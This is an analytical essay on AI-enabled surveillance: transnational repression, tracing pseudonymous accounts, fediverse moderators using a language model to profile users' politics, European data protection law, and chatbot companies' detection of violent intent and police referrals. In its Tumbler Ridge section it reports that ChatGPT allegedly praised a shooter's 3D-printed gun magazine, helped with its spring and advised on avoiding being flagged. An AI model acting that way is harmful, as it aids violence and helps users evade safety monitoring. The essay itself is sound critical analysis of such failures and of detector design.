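Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen responded to Anthropic's report in October with *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). Transnational repression is a government's use of threats or surveillance against its critics abroad. The privacy site anoni.net summarises their argument in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). They think the cases show that AI can replace some of the translators, analysts and engineers this work used to require, and can compile the information that diaspora communities leave scattered across social media and public websites. They credit Anthropic with publishing rare operational detail, but point out that its report covers only what one company could see over a short period and doesn't show that the surveillance led to physical attacks.

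Better evidence will be hard to get. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* notes that people in the targeted communities often face serious risks if they report what happened to them.

Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate kind of threat, preserve evidence of it, and warn the people affected. Google and Apple already notify users targeted by state-backed hackers, but someone profiled with Claude may never have used it. They therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they understand. This is sensible, although a vague warning could frighten thousands of people whom nobody is watching. In earlier interviews, Pundyk and colleagues found that digital threats left people afraid and isolated, and led some to censor themselves or give up campaigning.

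They also recommend that AI companies stop relying on obvious keywords and look for combinations of activity, such as monitoring social media while also locating people, inferring their politics and listing their vulnerabilities. A combination should be harder to disguise than a single word, but the company would have to infer the intent of its own users. A human rights group that tracks threats against its members might monitor the same accounts and map the same places as a security service. To tell them apart, the company would have to read many sensitive conversations, and it would sometimes be wrong. By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic or three other AI companies to the proposals.

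### When tracing an account is justified

The case for pseudonymity is clearest for dissidents, whistleblowers and people escaping abuse, who may lose their freedom or safety if someone names them. Ordinary people also use it to ask strangers about an illness, a debt, a loss of faith or a bad manager, because people at work won't find out. Lermen and colleagues warn that companies could connect such posts to customer records, and that fraudsters could use them to write more convincing scams. If people expect this, many will stop asking, even if nobody ever tries to link their accounts.

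Victims of anonymous abuse have a strong case for identifying the person behind an account. Someone who receives death threats or blackmail can't take a username to court. Banning the account may only lead the offender to open another. GitHub suspended the Jia Tan account, for example, but that could not stop whoever was behind it from starting again. If police can identify someone sharing images of child abuse, they may be able to protect a child. Investigators have long traced important targets by hand, and it would be odd to allow that but forbid them to use software.

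The starting point of the search matters most. A criminal investigation starts with evidence that a particular account was used for a serious offence, and investigators then look for its owner. The Iranian and Chinese operations instead collected information on large numbers of people and then looked for someone to suspect. A system that detects rare intentions and then automatically links accounts to people would do much the same, even if its operators meant well.

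Even after a serious offence, police should treat a match based on text as a lead, not proof. At 90% precision, one match in ten is wrong. The wrongly matched person will still resemble the account holder in job, home town and interests, because the match was based on those similarities, so confirming that they have the right job adds no new evidence. Police need independent evidence, such as login records or a seized device.

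The expense of tracing people used to limit it, even where no law did. Few people would pay an investigator for days of work to unmask a stranger who had annoyed them, but many could afford the few dollars per profile that Lermen and colleagues spent. Courts could restore some of that limit by requiring good evidence of a serious offence before the police link an account to a name. The requirement has to apply to the software as well as the officers. Mali's law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, but according to Anthropic, the consultant had the warrant check removed from the component that wrote reports on individual phone numbers.

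Police with a court order can often get an address or payment record from the platform, which is better evidence than a resemblance between two sets of posts. Text matching is most useful when no such record exists, or when the person searching has no legal right to see it, as with a stalker or a foreign government. A careful criminal can also have a model rewrite every message to disguise their style, which the woman asking about her router probably won't think to do.

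## Volunteer moderators who had an AI model profile users' politics

In 2026, volunteer moderators in the fediverse used a short script and a commercial language model to compile files on users' politics. They didn't need the users' names or the government resources that such work once took. The fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Each server, or instance, has its own administrators and rules.

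These volunteers have a hard job. *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who run or moderate instances. One said that the vast majority of their moderation concerned posts from other instances. Another said that reports of child sexual abuse images sometimes waited ten hours because nobody was online. Others complained of seeing the same spam repeatedly and of moderation screens that make it hard to work as a team. Reading through a user's old comments to settle one complaint is slow, so a tool that summarises them in seconds is tempting.

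### The disclosure and the reply

The political profiling became public on 4 May 2026 in *AI-assisted moderation in the fediverse is happening. Now what?*, a post on the website of PieFed, a program for running Reddit-like forums. According to the post, some popular instances had been using a script that sent a user's comment history to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-mini, with a prompt to "analyze this content for evidence of" a named ideology and identify related "tropes".

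The model's answer ran to several pages. It was presented as an analytic classification and not a moral judgement, and its conclusion was that the user was clearly aligned with the ideology. According to the answer, the pattern was "not accidental or isolated" and reproduced a particular country's public diplomacy. Hundreds of the user's comments followed, each with its date and a link.

PieFed removed the name of the ideology, the text of the comments, and the names of the instances and people involved. The post's author wanted to prevent harassment and give the moderators time to explain themselves. When asked for proof, the author claimed to have original material from the moderators' server, which the moderators had apparently exposed by accident.

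A member of one instance's moderation team replied in the fediverse discussion of the post. One of the team's moderators had written a script that downloaded a user's public comments into a text file, which moderators could search by keyword or skim. Any user could run the script. The member had also given such files to a language model "a handful of times" as a test. A couple of the summaries agreed with the member's own reading and a couple were badly wrong. The member concluded that the summaries added little and said the team had no plans to use them regularly. They also denied scanning users automatically and said that people made every decision.

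Critics then pointed to a public ban notice that linked to one of the model's assessments. The person confirmed that they had banned the user for Zionism and had linked the assessment because it matched their own view of the user.

This reply confirms that a moderator had a model assess a user's politics and cited the result in a ban. An administrator of a different instance also said they had seen the evidence, but thought a few moderators had built the tool themselves. PieFed's account is still the only source for the model's name, the exact prompt, and the claim that several instances were involved. The number of users profiled is unknown.

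A few tests can't establish an error rate, but they can show how the moderator used the results. If a moderator cites the model when its output supports their view and ignores it otherwise, the model doesn't affect the decision and only makes it look better supported. Someone reading the ban notice would see pages of apparently independent analysis without knowing that other summaries had been badly wrong.

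### What users said for and against it

Many users defended the moderators, or at least didn't think they had done anything new. They argued that fediverse comments are public and that AI companies have probably collected them already. Anyone with an account could download the same history, so the moderators hadn't abused any special access. Instances are also free to set their own rules, and a user who dislikes them can move. Some cared only whether bans were fair, whatever tool the moderators used. Others accused PieFed's developer of blaming whole instances for the acts of individual moderators while the two sides were already quarrelling. They also accused the developer of leaving out an earlier reply that answered some of the questions.

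The objectors replied that writing in public doesn't mean agreeing to have a company's model assess your politics. Some would have minded less if the instance had run the model itself. Others worried that a model asked to find something in a large amount of text will usually find it. Several wanted their own instances to defederate from (stop exchanging posts with) the ones responsible. One commenter wanted those instances named at once so that people would know which ones to leave.

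That last point answers the argument that unhappy users can move, since they must first know what the moderators do. The argument that the comments were already public is stronger, but it applies only to reading them. A casual reader learns very little from hundreds of scattered remarks, but a document that sorts them under the name of an ideology can follow the user from forum to forum.

### Asking for evidence of one ideology

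Suppose a user has written 600 comments, 30 of them about a war. In 12 of the 30 she repeats arguments common among one side's supporters, in ten she criticises that side's government, and in eight she asks questions. If a moderator asks a model for evidence that she supports that side, it can quote the 12 comments accurately and produce a convincing report. The report may leave out the ten critical comments, which would change a reader's mind, because the moderator asked only for evidence of support.

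The word "tropes" makes this worse because it implies that making an argument is a sign of membership. People with different ideologies can make the same argument, and people can also quote an argument to attack it. A longer history also gives the model more passages to choose from, just as it gives a detector more chances to be wrong.

PieFed asked whether a request to evaluate someone's political opinions would produce different results from a request for evidence to justify a ban. It probably would, although neither PieFed nor the moderators reported a comparison. The quoted prompt doesn't mention bans, but it gives the model a conclusion to look for. Bot-Mod's scoring of AI agents' answers, by contrast, also had to account for what an innocent agent would say.

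| Request to the model | What the answer can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find evidence of ideology X | Some comments resemble X | Comments that contradict X |
| Describe the user's political views, with evidence for and against | A tentative summary of opinions | Views the user never wrote about |
| Say whether the reported comment breaks rule 4, and quote the words that break it | A decision about one comment | A pattern across many comments |
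| List the user's replies to the person who complained | Whether the user keeps pursuing somebody | What happened in private or on another site |

A moderator could easily test a prompt by running it on the histories of volunteers who have stated their own views, including some who oppose the ideology and some who only discuss it. They could then ask the model about the opposite ideology. If it finds "clear alignment" with both for the same user, its answers probably reflect the prompt more than the user's views.

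Better wording of the request would reduce the bias but not the intrusion. Asking openly for someone's political views may even produce a more revealing profile than asking about a single ideology.

### Political opinion is not hostile intent

Inferring a user's political opinions is attribute inference, which is different from inferring what the user intends to do. Someone whose opinions most members find repugnant may post only about bicycle repair, and abusive messages may come every night from a user who shares the members' politics.

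Imagine an instance with 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 hold a certain opinion and 100 harass other people. Assume that those who hold the opinion are twice as likely to harass as those who don't. A model that identified exactly those 2,000 would catch about 33 harassers and 1,967 people who had harassed nobody, a precision of under 2% for harassment. It would miss the other 67 harassers, who don't hold the opinion.

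The answer PieFed published also went beyond describing the user's opinions and implied something about their intent. Saying that a user's arguments match a country's public diplomacy suggests that the user may be spreading propaganda on purpose. But a paid propagandist, a sincere supporter and somebody who reads the same newspapers might all write the same comments. To tell them apart, a moderator would need evidence from outside the comments, such as payments or coordination between accounts.

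Some communities ban the ideology itself, whether or not the people who hold it mean any harm. A forum for refugees, for example, may refuse to host people who defend the army that drove its members out. Such a rule is much easier to apply fairly if it covers what people post on the forum rather than what they believe, because a rule about beliefs gives moderators a reason to search everything people have written elsewhere.

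### How federation exposes people on other instances

Suppose a user joins an instance whose administrators have promised never to use AI. She comments in a cycling community hosted on a second instance, which sends her comment to every instance where someone follows that community. A moderator on a third instance can then download her comments and send them to OpenAI. She has never visited the third instance or seen its privacy policy, and her own administrators may not know what its moderators do.

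If her administrators find out, they can defederate from the third instance, but that instance can keep the copies it already holds, and her comments remain readable on the open web. Fediverse Report, a newsletter about the network, notes that defederation can also suddenly cut users off from their friends. It defends a server's right to defederate over a moderator's politics, but says that a server that does this consistently should have a public, explicit policy. It seems reasonable to ask the same of a server that profiles individual users.

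The ban notice exposed the profile even further. Lemmy, another program for running fediverse forums, keeps a public log of moderators' actions so that users can check for abuses of power. A link in that log let users discover what the moderator had done, but it also gave strangers a political profile of the banned user. A moderator can explain a ban without sharing such a profile by linking to the comment that broke the rule.

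### What European data protection law requires

Several users called the profiling plainly illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. They may well be right, although parts of their argument are less certain than they suggested. The law applies if the moderator or instance is established in the EU, and it can also apply to people elsewhere who offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

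The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but running a public forum is unlikely to qualify. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden who had published a web page about other parish volunteers. In 2018 it ruled that the Jehovah's Witnesses community shared responsibility for notes its members took about people they visited, because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it never saw the notes. An instance that encourages its moderators to investigate users might likewise share responsibility for their files, while a moderator who acts alone could be solely responsible.

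A December 2025 ruling may add to administrators' duties. In a case against the Romanian company Russmedia, the Court held that an online marketplace was jointly responsible for personal data in its users' advertisements and had to check the advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them. The company had reserved the right to use the advertisements commercially, so the ruling may not extend to a volunteer forum.

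A pseudonymous user's posting history is personal data if the user can be identified, directly or indirectly, by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. The user's home instance usually holds their email address and IP address, so the history is almost certainly personal data for that instance's administrators. A moderator on another instance has less information, but long histories often contain enough clues to identify the user.

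In September 2025 the Court ruled in EDPS v SRB that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. One user suggested on similar grounds that sending comments without usernames might be lawful. The records PieFed reproduced show no usernames, but each links to the original comment, where anyone can see who wrote it. In the same judgment, the Court also held that people's opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them.

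Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice held that this protection covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other information, such as a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. A year later, in a case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. A moderator therefore can't avoid Article 9 by saying that the model's output is only a guess, or that it is wrong. An assessment of someone's Zionism might also suggest their religion or ethnic origin, which Article 9 protects too.

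One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". If someone writes "I am a Zionist" or "I am a communist" on an open forum, a moderator can probably rely on the exception for that statement. The exception is much less likely to cover an opinion that a model inferred from hundreds of remarks. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In 2024 the Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to process data about his orientation that it had obtained elsewhere.

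Another exception lets non-profit bodies with a political aim keep such data about their members and people in regular contact with them. An openly political instance might try to use this exception, but it does not allow the body to share the data with outsiders without consent. The moderator had linked to the assessment in a public notice.

Even where an exception applies, the moderator needs a legal basis under Article 6 and must use no more data than the task requires. Keeping abuse off a forum is a legitimate interest, but sending a company hundreds of comments to judge one complaint will often be unnecessary.

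Someone who obtains personal data from another source normally has to tell the person within a month, or by the time they first share the data with someone else if they plan to do so. An exception applies where this would take disproportionate effort, but sending one message to a user the moderator is about to ban is easy. Users can also ask for a copy of the assessment or request its deletion, which answers two of PieFed's questions, though both rights have limits.

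The instance needs a contract with the AI company that limits what the company may do with the data. A volunteer who pastes comments into a personal chatbot account probably hasn't agreed to one. Sending data to the United States also requires a recognised safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses or the company's membership of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. Whether the company trains its models on the comments depends on the type of account and its settings, and PieFed's write-up doesn't include these details.

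Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score could count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a moderator who reads the comments and reaches an independent view, but it might cover one who bans everyone the model labels as aligned. Even then, losing access to a hobby forum may not be a significant enough effect. Article 9 is the bigger obstacle because it applies even when a person makes the decision.

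The rules on identifiability may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Under them, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, which might help a company that received comments without links or names. The published proposal left out a change, included in a leaked draft, that would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a political opinion. That change could have excluded many inferences.

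A regulator seems more likely to respond to a few tests by one volunteer with a warning than with a large fine, though this is hard to predict. An instance that routinely profiled users, kept the results and told nobody would face a much greater legal risk.

### What administrators would accept

Zhang and colleagues interviewed people in the moderators' position before the disclosure, so their answers reflect what they thought before anyone had taken sides. Most participants were found through referrals and a directory of instances running Mastodon, a Twitter-like program. A preliminary survey drew 27 responses, and 20 people from six countries took part in online sessions of about two hours.

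The participants first discussed three simple ideas: software that flags posts, software that explains its decisions, and settings for local rules. They then considered two imaginary cases. In one, an AI system automatically removed a long-standing member's post after several minor violations. In the other, an AI system learned from the server's own data. Two researchers independently analysed half the transcripts and agreed on a list of themes, which one of them applied to the rest.

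Nine of the 20 participants worked on instances for LGBTQ+ people, who have often suffered from automated moderation elsewhere. Eighteen worked with Mastodon and only one with Lemmy, which is much closer to the kind of forum in the disclosure. The sample therefore can't show what share of fediverse administrators hold a particular view. The participants were judging hypothetical tools, and people may accept more or less once they have used a real one.

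Many of the moderators wanted help with context. One wanted to see the message a reported comment was replying to. Another wanted to know whether a user had insulted a hundred people or had been fighting with one person for six months. A third hoped for a "vibe check" on how a user's long-term behaviour fitted the community. Others wanted translations, background on unfamiliar political disputes, fact-checking and a record of earlier warnings.

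Some of these requests are close to what the profiling script did, since a "vibe check" also requires a model to read a user's history. The important difference is that these requests are about conduct, such as whether someone keeps insulting people, and a moderator can check the answer by reading the insults.

The participants set limits that would have changed how the moderators used the script:

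- **Human responsibility.** They wanted AI to advise and people to decide. One administrator said that they would not pass their accountability for a mistake to the AI.
- **Reversibility.** The software should not be able to delete a post that a moderator can't restore. Several made an exception for child sexual abuse images. One wanted these deleted immediately even at the cost of false alarms, while another would still insist on being able to undo the action.
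- **Gradual use.** The software should begin by only making suggestions and should get more power only if it proves reliable.
- **Local data.** Many wanted the model to run on their own server. One said an instance might as well close if users learned that it was sending private data to an outside service. A few would accept a cloud service with strong safeguards and a plain explanation.
- **Notice and consent.** Several wanted an announcement and a chance to comment. Some went further and asked for a vote, an individual opt-in or time to move elsewhere.

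The team that replied to PieFed met the first condition, by its own account. Using an OpenAI model without notice would not have met the last condition, or the fourth for the many participants who wanted data kept local. This was a serious lapse by the standards of other administrators, even though the comments were public.

They disagreed about public posts, however. One thought that people who publish something can't complain when others use it. Another recalled the outrage when researchers collected public Mastodon posts without asking, and said that an administrator who did this would lose their users. A third pointed out that people on other instances had never agreed to let this server's AI use their posts. These comments were about training a model, not asking an existing one to read a user's history, but the last objection applies to both.

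### Other ways to keep abusers out

Moderators can often deal with spam and abuse without knowing anybody's politics.

| Method | What it examines | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up question | A new user's short answer | Careless spammers | Chatbots can write good answers |
| Shared fingerprints | An image or repeated message | Known spam and abuse images | New material has no fingerprint |
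| Shared account scores | Other instances' opinions of a user | Deciding what to check first | Mistakes and grudges spread |
| Rule-checking model | One reported post and a written rule | Routine complaints | Misses patterns across posts |
| Political profile | A user's whole history | Little, unless a rule bans the opinion itself | Confuses belief with conduct |

Mastodon and Lemmy both let administrators approve applications by hand and ask applicants why they want to join. Answering takes an honest applicant a minute and reveals only what they choose to write. The question used to stop many bots, which left the answer blank or pasted an advertisement, but a language model can now write a friendly paragraph about a hobby such as gardening for every application. Asking about the instance's own rules still shows whether the applicant has read them, though a determined abuser can read them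 too. Administrators also can't question people who join other instances, which are the source of much of the trouble.

Fediverse Report describes a PieFed service that gives each image a fingerprint, which any fediverse platform can use to find identical or very similar images elsewhere. Some administrators in Zhang and colleagues' study also preferred to exchange fingerprints of spam rather than users' raw posts. A moderator can check an image match by looking at the two images, and the match doesn't reveal the opinions of the person who posted them.

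Scores for accounts are riskier. One administrator imagined AI assistants on different servers asking one another whether anyone recognised a particular user. This could stop a harasser who moves from instance to instance. But if 20 instances each independently flagged 1% of innocent users, about 18% of innocent users would have at least one flag. Requiring several flags would help little if instances copied one another's lists. Another administrator said that a shared list of known offenders had already caused "a whole drama".

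Others suggested scoring whole servers, which exposes individuals less. These scores could still punish thousands of people for the behaviour of a few users on their server, and they might give the largest servers power over the rest. One administrator therefore wanted to see the settings of other servers' AI tools, to challenge any tool that was too strict.

A moderator can give a model one reported post, the surrounding conversation and the instance's written rule, then ask which words break the rule. Requiring the model to quote the text also worked well for DAO proposals. A small model running on the instance's own server may be good enough, and no comments would then leave that server.

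The local rule matters because communities use the same words differently. An administrator of an LGBTQ+ instance said that members call one another reclaimed slurs, which a general filter would remove. A model given the instance's rules can allow for this, but it may still be unable to determine who counts as a member, in which case a person should handle the complaint.

These methods would handle much of the routine work, but they won't catch someone who stays just within the rules while slowly driving another user away. To catch that, a moderator has to read several posts, but can start with the exchanges between the two users and leave the rest of the posting history unread.

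### Consent and appeal without a central operator

Consent is hard to organise across a network because an instance can hold a vote among its own members, but the person it profiles may belong to another instance and have no vote. An opt-in for the moderators' own users doesn't solve this. A simple rule would be to run history checks only on users who have opted in and to judge everyone else on the reported conversation. Spammers won't opt in, but moderators rarely need a spammer's full posting history.

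Appeals are just as awkward, because the fediverse moderator who imposed a ban may also hear the appeal, and no higher body can overrule the instance. On a commercial platform, a user can at least complain to the company that employs the moderator. A banned fediverse user can join another instance, but this doesn't restore access to the community they were banned from. Losing that community can be serious if it is the main one for their language or illness.

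Small instances could still offer a workable appeal. The moderator would privately send the user the rule, the comments that broke it and any AI assessment. A second moderator would read the comments before seeing the assessment or the first moderator's reasons. An instance with only one moderator could trade appeal reviews with another instance of similar size. During the appeal, the instance could mute the user instead of banning them, and keep their posts so that a mistake could be undone.

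Zhang and colleagues' participants also expected an apology and an explanation when the software made a mistake. One suggested that an AI system could ask users for clarification, because users sometimes become defensive when a moderator asks. This could work for a simple misunderstanding, if the user knows who will read the answer. But it would be a poor way to ask about politics, since users have no duty to explain their opinions to a volunteer's chatbot.

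## Violent intent in chatbot conversations and reports to police

Chatbot companies often know who their users are, because an account usually comes with an email address and sometimes a phone number or payment card. Judging whether a user plans to hurt somebody is therefore less a problem of pseudonymity than of inferring intent on a very large scale. Mistakes can also do more harm than in fediverse moderation, where a misjudged user may be banned from a forum. A chatbot company's mistaken report can send police to a user's home, and if the company decides not to report someone, it may have ignored the only warning of a murder.

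### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers read the messages. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but judged that it didn't meet the company's threshold for telling the police, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

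On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in the village of Tumbler Ridge. The victims were the shooter's mother and younger brother, who died at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (Owen, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*). The shooter then died by suicide. At least 25 other people were wounded.

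O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the shooter's account in June. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for reporting users to police, because a user may be about to attack somebody without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, it would report that account. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

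O'Leary says the work on the criteria was several months old, so OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen them before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts that the company had already banned for violence. That would have taken fairly little work, since those users were a tiny share of the total and reviewers had already found their messages worrying.

### What reviewers could have known in June

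Some employees wanted to call the police about the June messages eight months before the shooting, so hindsight is only part of the reason the messages now look like an obvious warning. Jia Tan's helpfulness also looked suspicious once the backdoor was discovered, but nobody had publicly accused the account of planning one while there was still time to prevent it.

Those employees' concern deserves more weight if they rarely raised it. If staff had asked managers to report three accounts that year, and one belonged to a future killer, the managers ignored a very good signal. The signal would be much weaker if there had been 500 such requests, though perhaps still strong enough to act on. OpenAI has not published how many accounts staff asked managers to report.

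Some of the most disturbing evidence dates from after the ban. Owen describes two Mother Jones reports, the more recent based on unnamed sources. In September 2025, the shooter reportedly showed ChatGPT a photo of a 3D-printed gun magazine that could hold 35 rounds, and the chatbot praised it and helped with a problem in its spring. It had also reportedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged. The employees who met in June could not have seen the September conversation. If the report is accurate, it is stronger evidence of failures in catching the second account and in ChatGPT's answers than of a bad decision in June.

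There were also warning signs on other services. The Decoder mentions an alleged simulation of a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox and posts in discussions of gun videos. OpenAI's reviewers would not normally see this activity, but police might have been able to connect it with the chats if they had had a reason to look.

British Columbia's government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence, but their claims have not been proven. OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. That may make it easier to establish what reviewers knew and when.

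### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation can lead to a report.

| Stage | What OpenAI does | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Scans content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and fingerprints of known material | Should a person look at this? |
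| Human review | Has trained staff read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time | Did the user break a rule, or might they act violently? |
| Enforcement | Bans the user, including their other accounts, subject to appeal | Should this person keep using the service? |
| Deeper investigation | Applies structured criteria to a limited number of cases | How serious is the risk? |
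| Referral | Tells the police, after consulting mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | Is there an imminent and credible risk to others? |

OpenAI could ban the Tumbler Ridge account without reporting it to police because a ban requires only a judgement that the user broke a rule in the conversation, while a report requires a prediction about what the user will do outside it. OpenAI says human review is important because automated systems may not fully capture intent.

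The software has to be extremely accurate to keep human review manageable. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Suppose its software flagged one innocent user in 10,000 each week, a false-positive rate 100 times lower than on the imaginary platform. Reviewers would receive 120,000 innocent people's conversations every week. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 500 people. Reviewers would also see the flag before they read the conversation, so they might repeat some of the software's mistakes.

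### How a malicious-intent detector works

*Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a first-stage detector from Apple called ADRAG. It labels a single request to an AI system as safe or unsafe in less than six milliseconds, so it can check the request before the system answers.

ADRAG is designed partly to supply missing context. Someone might ask a music app for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed", and a detector without the information that this is a song title may treat the request as dangerous. ADRAG keeps a collection of earlier requests labelled safe or unsafe, finds the ones most similar to the new request, and uses them as context when classifying it. If the collection includes the song title with a "safe" label, the detector can classify the request correctly without retraining.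 User reports, staff decisions and examples written by a language model keep the collection up to date.

Similar wording can also mislead. A harmless remark about disliking the colour black might bring up a racist sentence that uses almost the same words. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a "teacher" model on ordinary examples and also on deliberately bad ones. Some came with misleading cases that another model had written, some with cases that were only loosely related, and some had misspelled or reordered words. The training minimised this total:

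*L* = *L*₁ + λ*L*₂

Here *L*₁ measures the teacher's errors on ordinary examples, *L*₂ measures its errors on the bad ones, and λ sets the weight of *L*₂. A "student" model less than half the teacher's size then learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, which made the detector faster.

The student model had an average F1 of 0.821 across ten test sets, ranging from 0.636 on JailJudge, a collection of attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, to 0.985 on a set of plainly harmful requests. On average, it performed 98.5% as well as WildGuard, a safety model nearly 50 times its size.

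Looking up similar cases helped less than one might expect. Guo and colleagues ran a separate test on six datasets, training each version on only one of them.

| Version | Average F1 | F1 on Dynahate, a set of hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| No similar cases | 0.557 | 0.528 |
| With similar cases | 0.563 | 0.471 |
| With similar cases and training on bad examples | 0.600 | 0.516 |

Adding similar cases alone barely changed the detector's average performance and worsened it on Dynahate, where 71% of the retrieved cases had the opposite label to the request. This version also accepted only very close matches, so in four of the six datasets more than 80% of requests had no similar case. Most of the improvement came after the model learned to handle poor matches.

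Despite the paper's title, ADRAG detects unsafe requests rather than malicious intent. The researchers reduced every dataset's labels to "safe" and "unsafe", and in one dataset a prompt counted as unsafe if it was hateful, sexual, toxic or violent. By that standard, a novelist's murder scene could be unsafe even though its author wishes nobody harm, and a killer's question about a spring could be safe. ADRAG also judges one request at a time, but OpenAI points out that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations.

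It is hard to tell from these scores how ADRAG would perform on a real chatbot. Guo and colleagues use a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for safe requests and the F1 for unsafe requests, weighted by the number of each. If only one request in 10,000 were unsafe, a detector that never flagged anything would score above 0.999. Their main results don't include the false-positive rate, which a chatbot company would need to estimate precision. Eight of the ten test sets were supposed to contain unfamiliar data, but according to an appendix, the researchers used the training portion of each dataset to train the model and build its collection of cases. If so, those eight tests were easier than tests on unfamiliar data would be.

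### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is roughly one referral for every six million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome, and no figure for any earlier quarter.

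These two numbers aren't enough to calculate precision or recall. Precision requires knowing how many of the people referred were planning violence, and recall also requires knowing how many users were planning violence in all. The next table shows the best results OpenAI could have achieved at three possible base rates, assuming 200 referrals, each about a different person.

| Share of users planning serious violence | Number among 1.2 billion | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
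|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 100% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 60% | 100% |

The real figures could be far below these limits. If OpenAI doubled its referrals next quarter, it could have found more dangerous people, reported more innocent ones, or gained users.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt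 and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life, but the arrest doesn't prove that the man intended to act. If the replies are missing, a court can't tell whether he raised a violent idea himself or was responding to something the chatbot wrote.

The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but no particular statistics. To show how well the system works, the report would need at least these figures:

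- **Accounts at each stage:** how many the software flagged, reviewers read, OpenAI banned, and staff reported, with the dates of any changes to the thresholds.
- **Results of referrals:** how often police found a weapon or a plan, found nothing, or never followed up, with charges and convictions counted separately.
- **Missed cases:** how many known attackers had used ChatGPT without a referral, and what reviewers found in random samples of unflagged and dismissed conversations.
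- **Returning users:** how many people banned for violence opened another account, and how long it took to find them.
- **Mistakes and harm:** how many appeals succeeded, and how many people whom police later cleared had been injured, detained or taken to hospital.

Some of these depend on police forces telling OpenAI what happened, but the company could publish the first and fourth from its own records. It already publishes comparable counts for other activities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, but does not give a count of referrals for violence.

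Detectors of abuse images also show that a figure close to precision can be published. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at one company confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags from OpenAI's newest image classifier. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the older tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A reviewer can check an image by looking at it, but rereading a violent message doesn't reveal whether its author meant it.

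### The arrest in Florida

Anthropic also reports users to the police. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Claude's safety systems flagged the message and a human reviewer judged it a credible threat, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). After Anthropic reported it, deputies identified the woman, went to her home and detained her without incident. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony.

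The flag, referral, arrest and charge are matters of record. The claims that she wrote the message and that it was a criminal threat are allegations. Anthropic's view that the threat was credible was the judgement of one reviewer, not a court. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the sheriff told reporters that she admitted using Claude like a "diary". If so, she may not have expected anybody to read what she wrote.

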